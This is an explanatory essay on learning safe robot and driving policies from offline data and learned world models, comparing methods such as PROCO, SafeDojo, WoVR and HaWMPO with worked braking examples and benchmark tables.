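OASIS generates safe behaviour for datasets that have too little of it, but other datasets have too little unsafe behaviour. For example, if a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the recordings contain no collisions, although some end in states where the robot would certainly have collided without the supervisor. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls these irrecoverable states "safe-yet-infeasible". Its method, PROCO, generates the missing violations.

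A language model first turns a written safety rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The model is told to make the program cautious, so that it also flags states close to a violation. The software then tests the program, which should flag every one of up to 100 known violations and between 10% and 30% of the safe recordings. If the program fails, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.

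One task required staying at least 0.3 m from hazards. The first program used that distance and flagged 2% of the safe states. The second used 0.6 m and flagged 40%, so the language model chose 0.45 m.

PROCO then trains several dynamics models on the recordings. Starting from recorded states, it simulates one step of the current policy with random noise added, and labels the outcome unsafe if any of the five best models predicts an unsafe state. It keeps only the simulated steps that involve a violation. These steps help train the estimate of which states are recoverable, as in FISOR, but the policy copies actions only from the original recordings.

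Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks after removing all recorded violations from the training data. They combined it with FISOR and two methods from 2025, LSPC and CAPS. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the limit of 10 per run.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
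| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

FISOR's cost fell sharply, but its reward also fell by nearly three-quarters. On 5 of the 15 tasks where it met the limit with PROCO, its reward was at most 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the lowest total reward in the recordings. Such a policy may be safe mainly because it does very little. The comparison did not include OASIS, so it does not show which approach is better on the same data.

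Xue and colleagues also prove that PROCO will not make a base method's estimate of danger too optimistic, however inaccurate the dynamics models are. More precisely, for every recorded state, the estimated danger either does not fall or stays above the threshold for an unavoidable violation. The policy can still become less safe. On a task with a two-legged walking robot, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 times the limit and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

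In ablations that all used FISOR as the base method, removing the dynamics models raised the mean cost from 0.60 to 1.27, and removing the instruction to be cautious raised it to 1.51. Simulating five steps instead of one raised it to 4.41. Nearly all of that increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

This is a problem for failures that take many steps to develop. Suppose a cable on a test track catches every car 20 m from the wall, and the last recorded state has a car there moving at 20 m/s. One simulated step takes it to 18 m. If the labelling program flags only distances under 5 m, the step contains no violation and PROCO discards it. The simulation would have to run for eight steps to reach the flagged region. A 25 m threshold would solve this, but it would also flag a car moving at only 2 m/s. A rule based on stopping distance would be accurate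 for both cars, but writing it requires already knowing where the boundary is.

### When the labels are wrong

OASIS labels its data with three learned models, one of which, the inverse dynamics model, is sensitive to small errors in the generated states. Braking at 6 m/s² slows a car by 0.6 m/s in a tenth of a second, so an error of 0.1 m/s in that difference changes the inferred braking by 1 m/s². Random errors partly cancel out in training, but consistent ones do not. If the model always labels 6 m/s² as 5 m/s², the generated states show a car stopping in 33 m, but a policy that copies the labels needs 40 m and would hit a wall 34 m away at nearly 8 m/s.

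The theorem for generated data accounts for this error but has no separate term for errors in the reward and cost models. Its proof assumes that the policy stays close to data that resemble the best safe behaviour, so the labels matter only if they draw the policy away from those data. Wrong labels can do that because reinforcement learning favours actions that appear to have high reward and low cost.

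The cost model is likely to be least reliable when the data show mostly cautious behaviour. If no recorded driver crashed, a network can fit every example by predicting a cost of zero everywhere. Setting a higher reward target for the generator would then produce faster driving, all of which the cost model would label safe. PROCO's labelling program avoids this particular error because it comes from a written rule. But the rule must refer to quantities in the robot's state, so the current method does not work from camera images.

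### Sequences that no car could drive

OASIS starts each generated sequence from a recorded state and conditions it on a low target cost. If the starting state is irrecoverable, no low-cost continuation exists, so the generator must either exceed the target cost or produce impossible motion.

Suppose the generative model starts with a car 22 m from the wall at 20 m/s and generates a trajectory in which the car stops 2 m short of the wall. This requires braking at 10 m/s², but the brakes can reach only 8. The inverse dynamics model was not trained on any stronger braking, so it will probably label each step with something near 8 m/s². Every label looks plausible, but a real car that follows them hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The dataset also contains an escape from an irrecoverable state. This is worse than having no data there, because a method that learns which states are safe would move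 the boundary of the safe region closer to the wall.

Replaying the actions in a simulator, as Jackson and colleagues did, would expose this error. Without a simulator, an engineer could discard sequences that disagree with a separate dynamics model, or use a known physical limit to reject any step in which the car slows by more than 0.8 m/s. Yao and colleagues report neither check. Their policies' results in the simulator suggest that impossible sequences were not common enough to ruin training on those six tasks, but average cost does not show how many there were.

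### Learning from data without danger

A low-cost dataset can also include sequences that end where a crash is unavoidable. If a car starts 85 m from a wall and coasts at 20 m/s, a sequence of 32 states ends 23 m from the wall, too late to stop. The sequence still satisfies a low-cost condition because its total cost is zero. If the generator produces few sequences that start about 23 m from the wall and end in a crash, the policy's training data contains little evidence that coasting was a mistake.

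Among Xue and colleagues' baselines, FISOR trained without recorded violations had more than twice the safety cost of plain behaviour cloning. It could not distinguish recoverable states from irrecoverable ones, so it pursued reward. Behaviour cloning also exceeded the cost limit on every task, even though its training data contained no violations.

OASIS was less exposed to this problem in its own tests because it bases the cost it requests from the generator on the permitted limit. With a limit of 20, the generated data can still contain some violations. For a rule like "never hit the wall", the limit would be zero, and the closer the generator came to meeting it, the fewer crashes the data would contain for the policy to learn from. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating violations remains difficult with imperfect demonstrations.

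PROCO suggests avoiding this by keeping the examples that the policy copies separate from those that teach it what is dangerous. When Xue and colleagues instead used all the simulated steps to train every part of the system, the mean cost barely changed, but the reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05. They attribute this drop to model errors that disrupted the reward estimates. A generator for the car could likewise supply safe stops from 30 m for the policy to copy, and crashes from 20 m only to estimate which states are recoverable.

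## Can a policy practise safely inside a learned world model?

A car that practises braking in front of a real wall will sometimes hit it. A policy can instead practise without physical damage inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from each action. OASIS uses its generative model to produce a training dataset for the policy. When a policy practises in a world model, it chooses the actions itself, so the predictions also cover the states its mistakes lead to.

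The training repeats four steps:

1. Start the world model in a recorded state.
2. Let the policy choose an action, predict the next state, and continue from that prediction for a set number of steps.
3. Score the predicted states for progress and harm.
4. Update the policy so that actions with better predicted results become more likely.

For example, the imitator that brakes at only 5 m/s² cannot stop from 20 m/s within 30 m. An accurate world model predicts the crash, so the update makes gentle braking less likely in that state. Over many imagined runs, the policy learns to brake harder.

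### How large the penalty must be

In an early method of this kind, Thomas and colleagues subtract a penalty C from the reward at the failure and at every step after it. If C is too small, the policy may do best by collecting reward on the way to a crash. They find a large enough C by comparing the highest total reward possible for a car that is bound to crash with the lowest possible for one that stays safe.

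Let the reward at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. An irrecoverable state leads to failure within H* steps. The most a policy can earn from there is r_max for H* steps, followed by −C forever:

[r_max · (1 − γ^H*) − C · γ^H*] / (1 − γ).

A policy that stays safe forever earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe option therefore always scores higher if

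C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

For the car that never exceeds 20 m/s, H* is 25 steps. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, a car that can no longer avoid crashing can collect at most 22.2 in discounted reward before the crash. The discounted penalties after the crash total 77.8 times C. For the penalties to outweigh the rewards, C must exceed 22.2/77.8, or about 0.29 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 29 at the moment of the crash.

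The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay before the failure. It is 0.65 per step for a delay of 50 steps and about 150 per step for 500 steps. Underestimating the delay can make the penalty useless. If an engineer assumes a delay of 10 steps, a penalty of 0.11 seems large enough. But a car that earns the full reward for 25 steps and then crashes would still score about 14, compared with 0 for a car that stands still.

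This calculation assumes that staying safe may earn the minimum reward forever. If a safe driver can earn 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50, crashing is worse even without a penalty, provided that the reward stops at the crash.

### Allowing for errors in the model

The formula assumes that the model correctly predicts where each action leads. To allow for errors, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, and they score each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, the score is never too high, so any action that scores at least r_min/(1 − γ) is provably safe. In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this score.

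This guarantee does not hold for the practical algorithm, which trains several models and averages over their predictions because using the worst prediction made the policy too cautious to explore. The policy also runs in the real environment between rounds of imagined practice, so it still fails while it learns. On four simulated robots, the algorithm earned similar or higher rewards than safe learning methods that don't use a model, with far fewer failures.

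Thomas and colleagues also sketch a version for worlds with random outcomes, but it does not work as published. It rejects an action if even the best policy would then fail with probability p or more, and it assumes that any such action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards from 0 to 1, a sufficient penalty exists only if q · γ^H is greater than p. But q cannot exceed p, as they note, so no penalty is sufficient. For example, a 10% limit allows an action with a 9.9% risk and rejects one with a 10.1% risk, but their expected penalties are almost the same, so a small difference in reward can make the rejected action score higher.

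### Practising with video

Each robot's state in those experiments was a short list of numbers, and the engineer supplied a test for failure. SafeDreamer, published in 2024, added safety costs to Dreamer, a method that trains policies inside a compressed model of the environment. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes SafeDreamer as searching the world model for action sequences that satisfy a cost constraint.

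*SafeDojo* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere, extends the idea to vision-language-action models. Its world model is a video generator that predicts the next eight frames from the current image, a written instruction and the robot's next eight actions. One network estimates from each frame whether the task is complete. A second estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps from a compressed version of the recent images and the proposed actions.

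In each round, the policy produces 16 imagined runs from the same starting image. A run's reward is its average estimated success over all steps. Its cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision still noticeably raises the cost of a long run. For example, if four of 240 steps have an 80% chance of contact and the rest have none, the cost is 0.2, whereas an average over all 240 steps would be 0.013.

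The software then measures how far each run's reward and cost lie from the average of the 16, in standard deviations, and combines the two:

score = reward score − η · cost score.

The policy becomes more likely to repeat the actions of runs with a positive score. Suppose a run that squeezes past an obstacle has a reward one standard deviation above average and a cost two standard deviations above average. With η = 0.2, its score is 0.6 and training encourages it, but raising η to 0.6 lowers the score to −0.2, so training discourages it.

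The safety multiplier η changes after each round:

η ← max(0, η + 0.05 · (average cost − 0.2)).

η rises when the average predicted cost exceeds the budget of 0.2, which makes safety count for more, and falls when the cost is below the budget. This adjustment is slow relative to the 20 to 100 rounds of training, since even an average cost of 0.5 raises η by only 0.015 per round.

Like other cost budgets, this one applies to an average, so η can fall even if 3 of the 16 runs end in a long collision.

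### Did practice make the robot safer?

The SafeDojo experiments used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must move objects around an obstacle. SafeLIBERO has two levels of 16 tasks each. The obstacle is close to the target object on Level I, and farther away but in the arm's path on Level II. The robots trained only on Level I. A run is a safe success if the robot completes the task without touching the obstacle.

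The researchers ran all the competing methods themselves, starting from the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, which they had trained on collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS adds a safety filter based on a control barrier function. SafeVLA trains the policy under a cost limit in the original simulator. WMPO practises in a world model but has no safety cost. The collision-free rates in the table are averages of the per-task rates.

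| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: collision-free | Level I: safe success | Level II: completed | Level II: collision-free | Level II: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 88.5% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 68.3% | 46.1% |
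| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 73.8% | 49.6% |

On Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. The rates are consistent with 50 runs per task, or 800 per level, so the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. On Level II, SafeDojo's rate was 49.62% and SafeVLA's was 49.50%, a difference of one run in 800.

Most of SafeDojo's advantage on Level I came from completing more tasks. It avoided collisions in 72.8% of runs, compared with 71.3% for SafeVLA, and on Level II it collided slightly more often. The effect is clearer for WMPO, which has no safety cost in its training objective. It raised safe success on Level I from 39.0% to 44.9%, but its collision rate hardly changed.

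By contrast, the AEGIS filter produced the most collision-free runs but cut safe success on Level I from 39.0% to 28.5%, because the robot often failed to finish the task.

SafeDojo's lead was larger on real robots, in five tasks with a box in the way. It completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the box, while SafeVLA had 18 safe successes. WoVR, another method that practises without a safety cost, completed 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of those. SafeDojo's contact predictor trained on no real collisions, since the additional real-robot data consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The researchers advise caution because they ran only 10 trials per task.

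### Ablations and the safety budget

SafeDojo tests the parts of the method on one Level I task, moving a bowl onto a plate. η starts at 0.3 unless the table gives another value.

| Version | Completed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 48% |
| η not updated | 68% | 46% |
| No contact predictor | – | 38% |
| Unconstrained optimisation | 40% | 34% |
| No task reward | 3% | 3% |
| η starts at 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
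| η starts at 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| η starts at 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The contact predictor clearly helped, but there is little evidence that adjusting η did, since 48% and 46% are too close to tell apart. The starting value of η mattered much more. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered safe success by 10 points, which is more than SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA on Level I. The scores at 0.2 also match this task's scores in the main results, so the researchers seem to have chosen the setting on a task that counted toward the final average.

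Another test varied the evaluation's inputs. Safe success was 48% when the evaluation used the current imagined state and the proposed actions, 50% when it also used the predicted future states, and 36% when it used only the predicted future states. The researchers suspect that errors in those predictions made the evaluation less reliable.

The chosen policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. According to the paper, this does not show that the policy meets the original safety constraint in deployment. The simulator results support this warning: SafeDojo's policy still touched the obstacle in 28% of runs on the task used for the ablations.

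### How policies exploit model errors

Errors in a world model are especially harmful during practice, because training favours actions whose predicted results are better than their real ones. This can happen even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose there are 100 possible braking plans, and each would carry the car 1 m too far, into a wall. The model's predictions of where the car stops have independent random errors of about 1 m. It will still predict a crash for a typical plan, but the best-looking of the 100 will appear to stop about 1.5 m before the wall, and a policy that learns from predicted results will choose that plan.

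*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the real robot fails when it carries out the same actions. The paper attributes this mismatch to two causes. The model bases each prediction on its own earlier ones, so small errors grow. The policy also changes during practice and begins to try actions that are rare in the model's training data.

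WoVR addresses each cause. It starts some imagined runs close to recorded failures instead of at the beginning of the task, so the world model has fewer steps to predict before the decisive moment. Partway through training, it also runs the improved policy in the original environment and retrains the world model on the results.

WoVR outperformed WMPO on LIBERO, the benchmark on which SafeLIBERO is based, when each method had 2,500 trajectories from the simulator for each group of ten tasks. WMPO raised the starting policy's average success rate from 40.5% to 50.9%, while WoVR raised it to 69.5%. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the original 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%.

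These results measure only success. In the SafeDojo experiments, WoVR had a safe success rate of 37.6% on Level I, slightly below the 39.0% of the policy it started from. A more reliable world model does not make a policy avoid obstacles if touching them carries no penalty.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to detect the unreliable predictions. They have the world model predict the results of recorded actions and compare its video with what actually happened. A second network learns from these comparisons to give each predicted sequence an error score H from 0 to 1. During practice, the method reduces the reward R accordingly:

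adjusted reward = (1 − α · H) · R.

With α = 0.3, a false success with an error score of 0.8 keeps 76% of its reward, so it still scores higher than a correctly predicted failure with a reward of 0. If R also included a negative reward for collisions, the same formula would shrink that penalty when the collision prediction was unreliable. A safety cost would need the opposite adjustment, increasing when the prediction is unreliable.

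On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR that never retrained its world model reached 60.9%. In Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, the full WoVR averaged 80.8% on the same groups. Retraining may explain part of that difference, but the studies also differed in other ways, including how long the policy was trained. On a real robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the original policy in 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

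A later version, *WoVR+* (2026), still describes the problem of organising reliable practice in imagination as insufficiently studied.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

A world model with a lower average error can still produce a less safe policy, because average error does not measure whether the model is right where a decision depends on it. Suppose one model predicts a car's deceleration perfectly in 995 of 1,000 recorded steps. The other five steps involve full braking, and the model predicts 12 m/s² instead of 8. A second model underestimates the deceleration by 0.5 m/s² at every step. The second model's average error is 25 times as large, but a policy trained in the first could learn to brake too late.

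In the first model, a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in about 17 m. If a policy that practises in this model starts to brake about 17 m from the wall, the real car hits the wall at about 11 m/s. In the second model, stopping from the same speed takes 26.7 m, and a policy that starts to brake at that distance stops the real car with 1.7 m to spare.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. It cites research showing that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step need not correlate with how well a policy that relies on it performs. The survey proposes looking for errors that change a decision, for example by making an unsafe plan look feasible or by reversing the ranking of two plans. A 1 m error in the car's predicted stopping distance does not affect the decision when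 the car is 60 m from the wall, but it does at 25.5 m.

Realistic video is even weaker evidence. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plausible picture of the future does not show that the model has captured the effects of the robot's actions. A model could produce a convincing video of a car stopping whether or not the policy braked.

Good measures of uncertainty would help, but they have the same weakness. A model's confidence may match its errors on average and still be too high for the plans a policy selects, because the policy favours plans with the best predicted results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that a plan can meet every cost condition inside the model and still be dangerous, because the model underestimates the cost or because nobody included the relevant harm.

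A policy trained inside a learned world model can retain the model's errors after training, when it no longer uses the model. A safety filter can detect wrong predictions by checking its world model against each new camera image, but a policy running on its own makes no such check.

### Should the model contain unsafe states?

Designers can either restrict the generator to safe behaviour or include dangerous behaviour and label it.

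Leaving dangerous examples out of the training data works when the policy will only copy the generated trajectories, and it means engineers don't have to record failures. But a policy that practises in a world model chooses its own actions, including ones no careful driver would take, and the model has to predict their consequences.

Suppose every recorded car was already braking by the 30 m mark and stopped in time. If the policy coasts to the 20 m mark at 20 m/s, the world model has no example of the result. Since every approach in its training data ended with a stop, it may predict a stop here too. If it does, the policy receives a reward for coasting and no safety penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a dataset can contain many views of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action in it.

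An engineer could penalise the policy for actions far from the recorded data. This would prevent some crashes, but it would also discourage unfamiliar recoveries, such as braking fully when the recorded drivers always braked gently. The penalty also relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and the survey cites cases where such estimates were unreliable enough to impair the policy.

A world model for practice should therefore include unsafe states, labelled so that the policy is penalised for entering them. SafeDojo follows this design. For each group of four tasks, it trains its world model and contact predictor on 750 simulated trajectories with a collision and 750 without. Gorbov and colleagues likewise train their cost model on a balanced mixture of safe and unsafe states, so that the more common kind doesn't dominate the training data.

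But balanced data can distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose a certain camera view is four times as common before a collision as otherwise. In data with equal numbers of collision and collision-free runs, a collision follows this view 80% of the time. If only 2% of the robot's actual runs end in a collision, one follows this view only about 7.5% of the time. Overestimating the risk in this way need not change which actions look safest, but it makes a fixed budget such as 0.2 hard to interpret.

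People can also supply the labels. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person drives a simulated racing car inside a learned model for a few minutes and is free to leave the road or hit obstacles. The person then watches pairs of short clips from these drives, chooses the better clip in each pair, and can say that the other one was unsafe.

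The reason a person gives for preferring one clip changes the reward model's training target. In one suggested setting, an ordinary preference has a target of 0.75, which the model meets when the preferred clip's total reward is 1.1 higher. If the person rejects a clip as unsafe, the target is 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. In tests with real users, such reasons could make the car drive more safely, but sometimes worsened its performance or another aspect of safety.

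### Where examples of failure come from

A crash inside a world model is harmless, but the model can predict the crash accurately only if it has learned the relevant physics. Kazantzidis and colleagues, for instance, train their world model on recordings of earlier drives. If none of those recordings shows a car on the grass, the model has to extrapolate what happens there, and the person would be labelling predictions that may be wrong.

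SafeDojo takes all its collisions from a conventional simulator, which can reset the scene, and its policy then practises without collecting more. One SafeVLA policy had 4,282 unsafe runs while training in the simulator, 5.7 times as many as the 750 that SafeDojo used for the same group of tasks. This reduction would matter most if the failures were real, but 750 real collisions would still be far too many for a car. If a good simulator is available, the policy could also practise there directly, as SafeVLA does.

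Collecting failures by random exploration is even worse. Gorbov and colleagues prepare their models with 30,000 random steps in the environment, which is harmless in their simulated tasks. A real machine with a 0.01% chance of permanent damage at each step would have a 95% chance of being permanently damaged over that many steps.

A world model can predict some failures without having seen an example. Suppose its training data shows a driver braking fully from 20 m/s on an empty track and stopping after 25 m. A model that has learned this can predict that the car would reach a wall 20 m away, even though no recorded car ever hit one. The engineer adds the wall afterwards as a list of forbidden positions. The methods of Thomas and colleagues can use such a list because it defines failures in terms of the robot's state.

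Practising inside a learned world model does not work if the model's training data does not cover the physics of the failure. Recordings of a gripper holding a glass gently do not show how much force breaks it. Engineers can sometimes record cheap failures instead, such as spilled sweets, but the results may not carry over, as happened with another brand's stiffer bags.

Correcting the world model during training can also require unsafe runs. WoVR collects new runs, which can reveal that the policy has learned to exploit a success the world model wrongly predicts, but only when the policy fails in them. SafeDojo avoids further unsafe runs by keeping its world model fixed, so any such errors remain uncorrected.

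If a safety filter is available for the task, it could supervise the new runs. The recordings must then store the action the filter carried out, not the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes to coast toward the wall and the filter brakes at 8 m/s² instead. If the dataset pairs "coast" with the resulting drop in speed, the retrained world model will predict that coasting stops the car, and the policy will practise coasting to stop.
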